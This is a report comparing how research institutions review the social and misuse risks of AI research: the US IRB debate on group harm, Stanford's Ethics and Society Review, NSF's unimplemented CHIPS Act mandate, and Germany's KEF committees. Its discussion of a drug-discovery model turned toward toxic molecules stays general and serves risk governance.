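The disagreement about societal harm is sharpest in the United States, where, under the Common Rule, IRBs should leave the long-range effects of knowledge out of their risk assessments. Group harm is the kind of societal harm closest to their ordinary work. WHO gives the example of research that finds biological markers of addiction or chronic illness, after which insurers could charge more to everyone with those markers.

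In *Consideration and Disclosure of Group Risks in Genomics and Other Data-Centric Research*, Chapman, Quinn, Natri and colleagues (2025) argue that IRBs should consider harm to groups systematically and that respect for persons should extend to communities. They identify three parts of the Common Rule for re-examination: how IRBs weigh risks against benefits, what researchers tell people when asking for consent, and when an IRB may let researchers proceed without consent. They think researchers asking for consent should tell people about any potential harm to their group.

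They argue that the rule is poorly suited to research that mostly analyses data. Chapman said in Kusterbeck (2025), *Growing Ethical Concerns on Group Harm in 'Data-Centric' Research*, that such studies may pose little risk to individual participants but significant risks to groups and third parties. A board that looks only at participants will therefore find the study nearly harmless. Low risk to participants is also one of the conditions for waiving consent, so the people whose group has most to lose may never hear about the research. But WHO explains that international guidelines allow a committee to waive consent only if the risk is minimal for both the participants and the group they belong to.

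In *Looking Beyond the IRB*, Waeiss, Levi and colleagues (2025) agree that researchers have a duty to foresee and prevent group harm, and that communities at risk should have the power to protect themselves. But they think IRBs are the wrong place to address group harm.

IRBs are already overburdened, and their members get too little training and sometimes do not know the current rules well. They are poorly equipped to predict what happens after a study ends or to deal with the partnerships between universities and companies common in AI. Waeiss and colleagues add that there is still no strong evidence that complying with an IRB protects participants. Creating new regulatory bodies would bring other problems, such as poor communication between them and uneven enforcement.

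They also doubt that consent can do much about group harm. Someone who refuses to join a study because it might stigmatise their community will still suffer any stigma if enough other members agree to take part. Researchers may also define the group badly, for instance by using a broad ethnic label as a stand-in for the people they are studying. Waeiss and colleagues cite Doerr and Meeder's point that data analysis can create new groups, whose members would have had no reason to organise or choose a representative. Consent forms already contain more information than many participants absorb, and adding to them shifts the job of judging a study from the researcher to the participant.

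Waeiss and colleagues base these objections on the view that researchers are the main safeguard, because only they are present at every stage. They believe a strong focus on IRBs encourages researchers to treat ethics as someone else's job, and they prefer processes that make researchers think about harm and act on it. One is Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), in which other faculty members coach applicants before the university releases certain grants. Another is the European Research Council's practice of writing researchers' promises to reduce harm into the grant contract when a project raises complex ethical issues. Waeiss and colleagues would also reward ethical conduct in promotion decisions and pay for costly safeguards. They have a stake in this argument, since Levi and Magnus helped write the paper that introduced the ESR.

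### Which objections survive

Some evidence supports the objection about workload. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues of 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at ten large medical institutions. The boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of cases, but half of the reviews did not compare risks with benefits. Some members may have weighed them privately, and the study is old. Still, a board that often skips this comparison for participants is unlikely to do it well for an entire population.

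Workload would be a serious problem if IRBs had to review thousands of additional AI projects. But Chapman and colleagues mostly need IRBs to be allowed to ask about group harm in studies they already review, which makes workload a much smaller concern. A board could limit the extra work to studies that draw conclusions about an identifiable group.

Reviewers' lack of expertise is also a better argument against asking them for long-range forecasts than against letting them consider group harm at all. A sensible reviewer can see that a small town might object to being named in a study that looks for signs of addiction in its records. For harder cases, a specialist panel like Oxford's could help. Any alternative to the IRB would need similar experts, and Waeiss and colleagues admit that their preferred processes also require a great deal of work from other academics. They worry that these processes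 could turn into checklists at a larger scale, much the same complaint they make about IRBs.

The legal obstacle is real, but removing it might change less than Chapman and colleagues hope, because ethics committees also need a method for assessing downstream consequences and the time to apply it. Waeiss and colleagues write that only the United States forbids committees to consider these consequences. Oxford faces no such ban, and its policy already mentions social stigma and the exploitation of communities. Yet participants in its workshop found no workable way for committees to assess wider effects on society.

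It may be worth telling people about group harm when asking for their consent, even though this will not protect their group. A person might not want to contribute to a study that could hurt their neighbours, even if it will go ahead anyway, and they can't make that choice if they aren't told.

Waeiss and colleagues are less convincing on how to give affected communities a voice. They say that communities should have power over research that might harm them, but the processes they recommend rely mainly on academics advising other academics. They are right that compulsory consultation can burden the people it is supposed to help. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted committees to include the perspectives of people whom the research would eventually affect, and WHO suggests either permanent members or outreach to communities. Oxford has external members, but a volunteer from outside the university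 does not necessarily know anything about life in a refugee camp. A committee could partly address this by consulting a community only when a study singles it out, and by paying people for their time, but this would do little for groups that exist only as categories in a study's analysis.

Their faith in responsible researchers also looks optimistic after Zurich, where the team had a committee's advice and did not follow it.

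Another commentary, *Beyond Individual Responsibility* (2025), argues that group harm requires structural solutions aimed at justice, and that neither a better form nor a more virtuous investigator would provide them. Chapman and her co-authors answered their critics in March 2025, after 15 commentaries and an editorial. The title of their reply, *Wanted, but Elusive* (2025), suggests they do not think anyone has a clear solution yet.

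A limited version of their proposal still seems worth adopting. The US government could let IRBs weigh foreseeable harm to identifiable groups in the studies they already review, and require them to do so before waiving consent. This would not make IRBs responsible for all of a technology's future effects. It also would not cover the many AI projects, like the photograph model, that IRBs never review.

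## Stanford: review as a condition of funding

Stanford University created a separate review for AI projects that an IRB would not review, and made it a condition of some grants. Since 2020, researchers seeking certain grants through internal funding competitions run by the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) have had to complete an Ethics and Society Review (ESR). They describe how their results could harm society and what they will do about it, and a panel of colleagues responds before HAI releases the money. The IRB still reviews the treatment of participants.

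The idea for the review came out of a rejected grant application. In an email about the application, the philosopher Debra Satz said that IRBs look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, says in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts* that her comment put into words a doubt he had felt for much of his career. Satz and Bernstein designed the review with Margaret Levi, a political scientist, and David Magnus, a bioethicist.

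### How the review works

Suppose the professor with the photograph model applies for one of HAI's seed grants, which in 2026 pay up to $75,000 for a year. She attaches a one-page statement to her proposal. The instructions, Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, suggest three parts for each risk: a description of it, a principle that researchers in her field should follow to reduce it, and a specific commitment that applies the principle to her project. For the risk from a stalker, her principle might be that such models should not be able to locate private homes, and she might commit to removing pictures of homes from the training data and checking that the finished model can't place them.

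The designers began requiring commitments because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. Other applicants wrote about the safety of their volunteers, which is a matter for the IRB. Magnus recalled a project on wearable robots whose researchers had dealt well with every risk to participants but had not considered the privacy problems that might arise when people wore the devices outside the laboratory.

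HAI judges the scientific merit of all the proposals and sends the panel only those it would like to fund. The panel consists mostly of Stanford faculty, from fields such as computer science, history, medicine, philosophy and sociology. At least two panellists read each proposal, including one who knows the general field and one who brings a different perspective. Each writes comments and scores the project from 1 (no concern) to 5 (very concerned). The applicants never see the scores, which the chairs use to pick the projects that the whole panel should discuss.

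Every team then receives the comments, without the panellists' names, to avoid conflict between colleagues. The panel clears the projects that cause little concern and asks the other teams to reply. A chair then emails or meets each of these teams, and the team's answers and new commitments become addenda to its statement. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks. The ESR then sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

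If a team and the panel can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. HAI wanted to keep that power when it agreed to the scheme. Teams must go through the review, but the panel's verdict is advisory. Zurich's committee also gave only advice, but researchers there could run their experiment without responding to its advice, whereas a Stanford team that ignores the panel gets no money unless HAI's leaders overrule the panel.

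### Why the designers chose funding

A university has few opportunities to ask something of all its AI researchers. Most can start work without an IRB's approval, but nearly all seek grants. Bernstein called funding the "one point of leverage" in Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021).

Bernstein and colleagues also considered voluntary methods, such as checklists and drop-in sessions, but these mainly attract researchers who already care about the subject. Another advantage of review at the grant stage is that the team can still change its plans easily. The designers needed a funder willing to accept some inconvenience, rather than a new law or a different reading of the Common Rule. HAI had to add time to its schedule, estimate in advance how many proposals were coming, and let the panel contact applicants before they heard whether they had won.

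### Why it coaches more than it vetoes

Applicants read in the instructions that the ESR is meant to be a coach and not a reviewer. Its designers thought it was often impossible to remove every harm, so they asked for reasonable steps to reduce harm. They had also read research on how organisations respond to regulation, which suggested that people often satisfy a formal requirement without behaving any better. The panel can recommend against funding, but the designers regard this as a last resort for when long discussion has failed to produce a workable plan.

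The panellists found it easier to criticise than to coach. Academics spend much of their time criticising one another's papers, and they tended to treat the statements the same way. At least one wanted to veto several projects. Across the 35 seed proposals in the first year, panellists raised a new risk in 26, but suggested a specific way to reduce a risk in only six and a possible collaborator in two. One medical researcher complained that the panel had been little help with the hard part, which was deciding how much a concern mattered and whether the benefits outweighed it. On this evidence, applicants got less coaching than the name implies, and many wanted more.

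Of the sixteen researchers whom the evaluators interviewed, eleven thought that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, although five of these strongly preferred that it try revisions first. A medical researcher pointed out that an IRB would face serious consequences if it kept approving experiments that turned out to be harmful, while the ESR would not, and wondered how much authority the ESR should have. That seems a fair objection to letting the panel make the final decision. An engineer argued that troubling research will happen anyway, so it is more important to investigate the problems than to stop people working on them. This may be a reason to hesitate before refusing a project, but the panel would still have good reason to ask about safeguards.

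### The first year

The ESR reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams (29%) to respond to its comments, and three of those ten had to respond more than once. It eventually supported every project.

The commitments the panel accepted varied a good deal in strength. One large team planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whose data would train the tutors, whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design the tutors for classrooms with a teacher present, to test them with diverse groups of students, and to work with experts on educational equity. At least the first two promises affect the product itself.

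Another team was working on non-invasive ways to sense stress at work, and recognised that oppressive employers might use the technology for surveillance. Its first statement promised only to take privacy seriously. After further discussion, the team promised to explain the privacy features and their importance in every paper it published. The panel thought that this, together with the conversations, was enough for the level of risk. The explanations might influence other engineers, but an employer who wants to monitor staff can leave those features out.

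The panel required even less of a seed project on models for interpreting remote-sensing data. The researchers feared that authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that such states already had the means to build their own, and promised to work only on sustainability. The panellists replied that naming a possible misuse does nothing to prevent it. They suggested that the team gather data on how people in each area were already being monitored, but didn't require an answer.

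The designers then surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 seed grants and heard from 23 projects. The published percentages are consistent with 26 respondents, so some projects probably sent more than one survey response. 58% of respondents said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All were willing to go through it again (87% to 100%), though 37% of those whom the panel had not asked for a reply would do so only if they had to.

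The interviews help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four of the sixteen researchers could name something they had changed, and two of them called the changes significant. Six more expected an effect but were too early in their work to point to one. Five saw no change, and one could not act on the panel's comments because the team had already collected its data.

Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, and her team planned buildings that sense how their occupants are feeling and adjust to them. The panel worried that an employer could use the sensors to watch staff, which the team hadn't thought through. Billington said her group had since begun to consider new ways of aggregating and anonymising the data, and was studying how people did and did not want others to use it.

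This is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. The researchers were reporting on themselves, nobody had measured their habits beforehand, and there was no comparison group of similar teams without a review. A few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the ESR. Everyone in the survey had already won HAI's approval on merit, and the survey left out the large grants, where the panel asked the most questions. The people who designed the ESR also designed the evaluation, although they brought in others to conduct the interviews. The evidence also comes from only one university. The results support the fairly modest claim that writing a page and getting comments from colleagues led a number of researchers to think of new problems, and a few to change their plans, and that they found the effort acceptable. The results don't show whether any project did less harm.

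### The risks in 160 proposals

By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. In a letter to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research across most of the sciences, Stanford HAI (2024) reported how often each kind of risk had come up. The ESR's staff count the risks by classifying each proposal's content and the panellists' comments.

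| Risk | Share of HAI projects |
|---|---|
| Bias in the data or the results | 80% |
| Deliberate misuse | 61% |
| Making existing inequities worse | 60% |
| Loss of privacy | 45% |
| Harm from errors or malfunctions | 34% |
| Leaving affected communities out of design and use | 26% |
| Users misapplying or misreading the tool | 23% |

These figures reflect which harms people thought of and don't measure how likely or serious each harm was. A biased tool for recommending library books and a biased tool for diagnosing cancer would both count towards the 80%.

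Misuse seems to have become a more common worry. In the first year it came up in ten of the 35 seed statements and eight of the panel's responses, so in at most 18 projects (51%). However, the ESR had changed its categories in the meantime and begun to give applicants a list of common risks that included dual use. People are more likely to mention a risk they have just seen on a list.

Even so, 61% is surprisingly high for a university's ordinary AI research. If that share of projects raises the possibility of deliberate misuse, a rule that sends every such project to a full committee would cover most of the research. The panel has to separate the few serious cases from the many in which misuse is merely conceivable, and the percentages don't help with that. Stanford HAI recommended looking at where people will use a technology as well as at the technology itself. With the cancer tool, for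 instance, the panel and the researchers considered whether insurers could use its results to deny claims.

### A model that predicts toxicity

One of the more serious cases was a proposal for a model that predicts how toxic new chemicals are, which could help chemists abandon dangerous compounds early. While using the examples in the ESR's instructions, the researchers realised that someone could also use the model to find and develop toxic chemicals. A 2022 study of toxic molecules and drug-discovery software had already shown that this concern was realistic.

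The team offered to publicise the tool's appropriate uses and to set up some form of oversight to monitor what people did with it. The panel wanted more because the tool would be so attractive to malicious users. The panel was right, since a notice about proper use mainly reaches people who already mean well. Monitoring is more useful, but it works only while the team controls access to the model, because the team can't see what people do with their own copies.

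The researchers consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, and concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate. They voluntarily returned to the ESR for more help, which prompted it to develop a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

Trotsyuk, Waeiss and colleagues published such a framework in the 2024 paper *Toward a framework for risk mitigation of potential misuse of artificial intelligence in biomedical research*. Under the framework, researchers should look first at existing ethical guidance and regulation, then at ready-made technical tools, and then at protections they could build into their own system. If the danger still outweighs the benefit, they should look for another way to answer their research question or choose a different one.

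That last step goes further than the ESR's usual approach, because it provides for projects that have no adequate safeguard. The toxicity case also shows that coaching depends heavily on the people involved. The panel recognised that the first plan was too weak but had no better one ready, and the team was willing to keep looking. A less patient team might have only added a paragraph to its statement. Stanford HAI does not report which safeguards the researchers adopted, so outsiders can't judge whether they were sufficient.

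### Work funded elsewhere

The ESR has no authority over a project that doesn't need HAI's money. If a company paid for the photograph model, no one at Stanford would ask the professor for a statement.

Bernstein and colleagues argue that the ESR doesn't threaten academic freedom because researchers can go to other funders. But the review offers less protection when researchers can easily avoid it this way. If every funder adopted a similar review, protection would improve, but the argument about academic freedom would no longer hold. They acknowledge this and suggest that an ESR should publish the principles it uses. That would help, though they also admit that they have no settled rule for how much mitigation is enough.

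How much the gap matters depends on which researchers the review is meant to influence. Many people who build a risky system have not thought about how others might use it, and few of them would turn down $75,000 to avoid writing a page. The review can help them even though they are free to leave. It is a poor defence against a team that has considered the danger and intends to go ahead anyway, and such a team may well have other funding.

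### Promises that nobody checks

A commitment does little if researchers forget it once they are funded, so Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for a short update in each project's annual report. This does not yet seem to be routine. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires a final report within thirty days of the end of the project. The required contents are findings, impact, future plans and publications, and do not include what happened to the promised safeguards. HAI may ask about those separately, but a firm condition would probably be on the list.

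By then the researchers have also spent the grant, so HAI's only leverage would be the next one. HAI could put the promises in the grant contract, as the European Research Council does in complex cases, or ask for a paragraph on each promise in the final report, which the panel would see when the researcher next applies. Checking would be easier with the larger grants, because HAI could do it before awarding the second round of money. According to Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, winning teams get up to $500,000 in the first year and then compete for up to $2 million more on the basis of a progress report, a presentation and an interview.

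Without some check, the review could end up mainly protecting the researchers. In the first-year survey, 73% agreed that it had made public criticism of their project less likely. That may be because the projects had improved, but it may also be because researchers can now point to a panel that had no objection. Bernstein and colleagues recognise that a review that is too gentle could become "ethics washing", a show of concern that changes nothing. They also expect the panel to miss a serious harm sometimes, and suggest that it then publicly acknowledge the mistake and consider how to do better.

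### Six years on

The ESR is still running. HAI's 2026 seed competition required the one-page statement and listed the panel's recommendation among its seven selection criteria. The competition closed to applicants in August and planned to make about 25 awards.

It is less clear whether the ESR still covers the larger Hoffman-Yee grants. In the 2026 call, HAI asks applicants about "risks and payoffs" but doesn't mention the review, although the separate requirements for full proposals may include it. If HAI has dropped the review for these grants, that would be a loss, because the panel questioned Hoffman-Yee projects most in the first year.

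The designers hoped that other universities would copy the ESR, and in 2021 they planned to share their forms, review procedures and example cases. Other research areas at Stanford, including sustainability and elections, had already shown interest. But there is little public evidence that any other university now withholds grants until researchers have addressed the harm their results might do to society.

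The time reviews take may be part of the reason. Magnus said that the biggest challenge was scale, since a panel that can handle 35 or 40 proposals can't handle 400 or 4,000. Bernstein and colleagues estimated that staff or postdoctoral researchers could sort the proposals first and roughly halve the number that faculty have to read. At a large university, that would still leave a lot of reading for faculty who also have their own research to do.

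A larger funder can divide the review among more people. The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme ran an ethics review of every proposal it was considering for funding. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist, independent experts screened the proposals, and those with serious or complex issues went on to a fuller assessment. At the European Research Council, staff did a preliminary check so that the experts did not have to screen every proposal. The process differed from Stanford's, but it shows that a funder can require ethics review across a whole research programme.

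### The National Science Foundation's unfinished mandate

Section 10343 of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 could have extended part of Stanford's approach across the United States. It requires NSF to revise its instructions so that applicants address ethical and societal considerations, where these apply, before NSF makes an award. Applicants may describe any "readily foreseeable or quantifiable risks to society", explain how they would reduce them, or state that they see none. NSF must consider the answers in its review, but its director decides how much they affect the award.

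If NSF carried this out, a researcher who applied there for funding to avoid Stanford's review would face similar questions. NSF already knew about the Stanford scheme because one of its grants had supported the work.

The law gave NSF until August 2024 to act. NSF asked the public how to do so in its *Request for Information on the CHIPS and Science Act Section 10343* (2024), published on 27 August, after the deadline had passed. It later extended the closing date for replies from 15 November to 13 December.

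In its reply, Stanford HAI proposed expanding the "Broader Impacts" statement, in which NSF applicants already describe how their work could benefit society, to cover how it might do harm. NSF could then add one or two reviewers with suitable expertise to its panels, which would probably take less time than creating a separate process like Stanford's own.

COGR, an association of more than 220 American research universities and related institutions, was much less keen. Its *Response to NSF RFI on CHIPS and Science Act, Section 10343* (2024) called it an "impossible task" to predict what an unknown wrongdoer might do with basic research. COGR also warned that another requirement could put scientists off any research that carries risk, or drive them to companies, which have fewer such rules. It suggested that NSF identify its higher-risk programmes and ask for a detailed assessment only there.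 Other applicants could sign a standard statement that they had considered the risks and found no significant ones, with space to describe anything unusual.

The toxicity proposal is a counterexample to the strongest version of COGR's claim, because the researchers spotted the danger themselves with the help of an example on a form. The law also covers only readily foreseeable risks. But COGR was right that reviewers would need training, and that without it they might mark down ambitious projects just because applicants were candid about risk. COGR's standard statement is also similar to the law's option of saying that no risks are apparent. The two sides disagreed less than their language suggests, and NSF could have combined Stanford's question with COGR's lighter treatment of low-risk work.

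It does not appear to have done either. NSF published a draft of its next proposal guide on 12 December 2024, a day before public comments on Section 10343 were due, so the draft can hardly have reflected all of them. COGR's *Response for Comment Request* (2025) covers that draft in detail, including the rule for putting NSF's logo on equipment, but does not mention a statement of societal risk. COGR would probably have objected if it had found one.

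NSF then postponed the guide. Its *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025), issued that December, explains that the agency was waiting for the government to revise its general rules on grants. Meanwhile, NSF made sixteen changes to the existing guide. Some put other parts of the CHIPS and Science Act into effect, such as limits on funding universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes, but none dealt with Section 10343. In the same month, the National Science Board, which oversees NSF, published a report on how the agency judges proposals. According to AERA's *NSF Unveils Reorganization and Updates to Merit Review Criteria*, the report recommends that NSF-funded research deliver benefits to society, including economic competitiveness and national security.

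NSF (2026) invited comments on a draft replacement for the guide until 24 August 2026 and planned to issue the final version in the early to middle part of the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. FASEB's *Washington Update* highlighted changes in the draft on matters such as public access to papers and research security. As of early December 2026, more than two years after the deadline, there is no public sign that NSF has told applicants to address the harm their research might do to society. NSF has archived its request for ideas but has promised one more thirty-day comment period before the new guide becomes final.

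## Germany: advisory committees without fixed red lines

Most academic research institutions in Germany now have a committee, or at least a designated person, whom researchers can consult about possible misuse of their work. These committees can advise on research in any field, whoever funds it, whereas Stanford's panel reviews only applications for funding from one institute. Like Zurich's committee, they usually cannot stop a project, and in most places they learn of one only if the researchers consult them.

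Germany's advisory committees on risky research are called KEFs, from the German for Committee for Ethics in Security-Relevant Research. They exist largely because of the German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds much of the country's academic research, and the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences.

### From bird flu to a national system

Germany's system grew out of a dispute over virus research. Around 2011 two research groups worked out how a dangerous bird flu virus could gain the ability to spread through the air between mammals. They wanted to help others recognise natural variants that were developing this ability, but critics feared that the altered virus could escape or that the results could be used to make a weapon. Britta Siegmund, a vice-president of the DFG, said in an interview (Dreyer 2026, *Militärforschung*) that Germany then debated for a long time whether it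 needed a law, and that scientists argued for regulating themselves.

The DFG and the Leopoldina published recommendations in 2014, adapted from rules that the Max Planck Society, which runs many of Germany's leading research institutes, had adopted in 2010. The revised version, *Wissenschaftsfreiheit und Wissenschaftsverantwortung* (2022), urges researchers to do more than obey the law. They should work out how others could misuse their results, reduce the risk where they can, and think about what to publish. As a last resort, they should wait for a moratorium or drop the project. They make this decision personally and have to justify it themselves. The recommendations are mainly for publicly funded research, since employment law gives companies much more say over what their researchers do.

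The two organisations also set up a Joint Committee, which first met in February 2015. It normally has twelve members from different disciplines. Those listed on the Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research* page include Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning. The Joint Committee encourages institutions to set up KEFs, gives them templates and brings KEF members together to compare experiences. It leaves individual projects to the institutions carrying them out. If a KEF can't handle an unusual case, the Leopoldina can appoint a group of experts to weigh the risks and benefits.

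### What counts as research "of concern"

The Joint Committee calls research security-relevant if it could produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It calls such research "of concern" only if the misuse could be direct and the potential damage is significant.

The broad definition covers a lot. Siegmund told Dreyer that anyone with some imagination who has read enough crime novels can find a security risk anywhere. She said that little still qualified once the Joint Committee had settled on the strict test.

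The word "directly" narrows the definition most. To judge whether research could be directly misused, a KEF should consider what skills, knowledge and equipment the wrongdoer would need. The professor's photograph model could therefore be of concern if she puts it online, but not if she publishes only a description of the method. The definition doesn't specify whether serious harm to a few people counts as "significant", as when a stalker finds his victim and may kill her.

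Both definitions are about misuse, so a KEF has no particular reason to ask about accidents or harm from lawful use. It would discuss the stalker, but probably not the insurers checking their customers' holiday pictures. Bias, the most common worry at Stanford, would mostly be outside its remit.

*Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, the Joint Committee's fifth progress report (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024), gives seven examples of research of concern, three of which involve AI. One is a model that predicts people's sexual orientation from portrait photographs, which a government that punishes homosexuality could use against its citizens. Another is software that finds security flaws in routers, phones and laptops so that their makers can fix them, but attackers could use it on the many devices that nobody updates. The third is a drug-discovery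 model used to find toxic molecules.

### How a project reaches a KEF

In 2016 the Joint Committee published model statutes for institutions to adapt. They state that researchers "should seek advice from the KEF before carrying out a research project" that carries significant security-relevant risks. "Should" is weaker than "must", and the rule depends on researchers recognising the risks themselves. Siegmund believes that many lead researchers don't realise that the responsibility is theirs.

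Some institutions are stricter. Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre in western Germany, requires researchers to consult the KEF on security-relevant projects, and administrators, such as those who handle outside funding, check that they do. The KEF's advice is not binding either, but researchers can't simply ignore it, because it goes to the executive board, which makes the final decision. In one case, researchers wanted to work on an energy project with a foreign military partner. Jülich has a "peace clause" that commits it to peaceful research, and it was unclear what the team would be free to publish. The KEF advised against the project because it couldn't rule out that the product would mainly serve military purposes.

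Funders also push researchers towards KEFs. The DFG asks all applicants to check their projects for misuse. Applicants who see a direct risk of significant harm have to explain how the risks compare with the benefits and how they could reduce the risks. If their university's rules require a KEF's opinion, they should attach that opinion. The federal research ministry was stricter in its calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology. Applicants who saw a risk had to involve their KEF if they had one.

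If the professor applied to the DFG for money, she ought to mention the stalker. But she also decides whether there is anything to mention, so if she hasn't thought of him, or thinks him unlikely, she can in good faith apply without mentioning him.

About two-thirds of the institutions with such an arrangement use a permanent committee, and most of the others rely on a commissioner, one person who looks into cases on request. Fifteen Bavarian universities share a committee. More than a third of institutions have given the job to an existing ethics committee. At the University of Mannheim, that committee adds two members with relevant expertise when a case raises security questions. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert note that the application forms of such committees still focus mainly on the welfare of test subjects, which is of little use to teams whose projects don't involve any. The informatics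 department at the University of Hamburg has its own ethics committee, whose questionnaire also covers misuse and military use.

### Fifteen questions and a model for finding toxic molecules

In 2020 the Joint Committee wrote fifteen guiding questions, based on what KEFs had told it about their work and on existing checklists. Researchers answer three of them to decide whether they need advice. The KEF uses seven to examine the project and five to reach its conclusion.

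*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), a study by Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins, is a good test case. Drug developers use software to predict which candidate drugs would be toxic so they can avoid them. Urbina and colleagues changed the settings of such software to search for highly toxic molecules instead. Within hours it had identified thousands, most of them previously unknown and some potentially usable as weapons. The researchers did not make any of the molecules, and they published the study to warn other scientists.

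Some members of the Joint Committee later tested the committee's guiding questions on this study in a simulated consultation. *Applying Ethics in the Handling of Dual Use Research* (2024), by Jakob, Kraemer, Kraus and Lengauer, describes the consultation. Three of the four sit on the Joint Committee, so this was not an outside test of the questions. The answers below are a reading of the published facts, not the simulated committee's answers.

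| Guiding question | Answer for the toxic-molecule study |
|---|---|
| **For the researchers** | |
| Is the project likely to be security-relevant? | Yes. The team was deliberately looking for harmful substances. |
| Could partners add to the risk? | There is little sign of it. The researchers came from non-military institutions. |
| Does it conflict with the law? | Developing chemical weapons is illegal. A computer exercise meant to warn about them is different, but a compliance office should confirm this. |
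| **For the KEF's examination** | |
| What do the researchers and sponsors want to achieve? | They want to show developers and policymakers that a medical tool can do harm. |
| Does the KEF have enough expertise? | Probably not. It would need to consult specialists in toxicology, machine learning and chemical weapons. |
| Can it specify and weigh the benefits and risks? | Only in part. Nobody knows how many of the molecules someone could make, or whether they would work as predicted. |
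| Are the risks new? | Partly. The software already existed, but the demonstration and the list of molecules did not. |
| How likely are the findings to spread and lead directly to misuse? | The idea will spread once the team publishes it. Using the list would still take skill and a laboratory. |
| How large could the damage be, and are there countermeasures? | It could be very large. Unknown substances may be hard to detect or treat. |
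| What harm could come from not doing the study? | Developers might remain unaware of the danger while someone hostile discovered it. |
| **For the KEF's conclusion** | |
| Is direct misuse with significant damage very likely? | It is unlikely from a general warning. The list and the altered software are much more dangerous. |
| Should the KEF look at the project again later? | Yes, when it can see the results and before the team publishes anything. |
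| Is the project compatible with the constitution and the institution's rules? | Probably, even under a peace clause, since the purpose is to prevent harm. |
| Can conditions or changes to the publication reduce the risk enough? | Probably, if the team keeps the list and the altered software private. |
| How can the researchers become more aware of the ethical issues? | This team already is, but it should also plan how to store or destroy the results. |

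Given these answers, a KEF would most likely let the study go ahead if the team published its warning in general terms, withheld the molecules and the modified software, and showed the KEF the manuscript before publication. KEFs have imposed similar conditions on research with viruses.

Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out that the warning itself could give someone the idea of running a toxicity filter backwards. This risk is real but probably small, because the idea is not hard to come up with, and anyone who could make and use an unknown poison would already know a lot of chemistry. Many of the people building these tools, however, had apparently never considered it.

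Urbina and colleagues wrote that they had worked with such models for years without thinking about misuse, until they were invited to speak at a conference on the subject. They worked with an American company, so no KEF could have reviewed their research. But a German team in the same position would have honestly answered "no" to the first guiding question, and its KEF would not have heard about the original tool. It would have seen only the later demonstration, when the researchers were already being unusually careful. A compulsory form with examples, like the one that alerted Stanford's toxicity team, seems a better way than voluntary advice to reach researchers who haven't thought about misuse.

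### Why the Joint Committee draws no red lines

In introducing its questions, the Joint Committee says it does not want to prescribe "generally valid ethical criteria or 'red lines'". It wants researchers and KEFs to weigh each case within their institution's own framework and to get better at handling such risks independently.

The DFG and the Leopoldina think fixed rules suit research badly because its methods keep changing and it is hard to predict how others will use its results. Dropping a project can also do harm, for example if it would have led to a vaccine. The software for finding security flaws would be hard to regulate with a fixed rule, since a ban would take away one way for router makers to find their mistakes, while attackers could still develop something similar.

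Germany's red lines come from the law and from universities' own rules, not from the Joint Committee. The law forbids developing nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Many universities have also adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful purposes only. North Rhine-Westphalia removed such a clause from its higher education law in 2019, while Thuringia's law requires universities to adopt one. These clauses became more controversial after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At a 2024 meeting of KEF members, participants debated whether a university could still justify refusing on principle to work with the German armed forces, which defend the country and answer to parliament.

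This history gives some support to the Joint Committee's caution, because a rule that one generation of professors considers plainly right may seem naive to the next. The history also shows that KEFs can apply a fixed rule when they have one, as Jülich's did.

For an AI model developed without a military partner, a KEF has little comparable guidance. It has to decide how much damage is "significant" and when a team has reduced a risk "sufficiently", and a KEF at another university could decide differently. The Joint Committee recognises some of this, and in 2024 it was planning to discuss revising the questions and the definition of research of concern, and to consider publishing concrete strategies for reducing risk. A KEF could use worked examples, such as a case in which a team should withhold a trained model, without treating them as red lines.

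### What the committees have done

By September 2024 Germany had at least 122 KEFs or similar bodies, which advised more than 300 institutions. Growth had levelled off over the previous two years, though 24 more institutions were planning or discussing a KEF. Most universities of applied sciences had no KEF outside shared arrangements like the Bavarian one. Some large universities also had none, including Goethe University in Frankfurt, which did have a civil clause.

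The Joint Committee learns about cases by surveying the institutions' contact persons for security-relevant research. For 2022 and 2023, 72 of 142 (51%) replied. Of the 59 KEFs at their institutions, eleven had together advised on at least 30 potentially security-relevant projects. The rest, roughly four out of five, apparently had no case to report. The true national total is probably well above 30, since the figures leave out about half of the KEFs.

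Across all four surveys, KEFs discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, an average of about fifteen a year. Nine of them (7%) ended in wholly negative advice.

For 2022 and 2023, the contact persons reported that KEFs had cleared at least seven projects, attached conditions to eleven and advised against two entirely. KEFs also advised against parts of at least two others. These figures don't add up to 30, presumably because some respondents left out the result.

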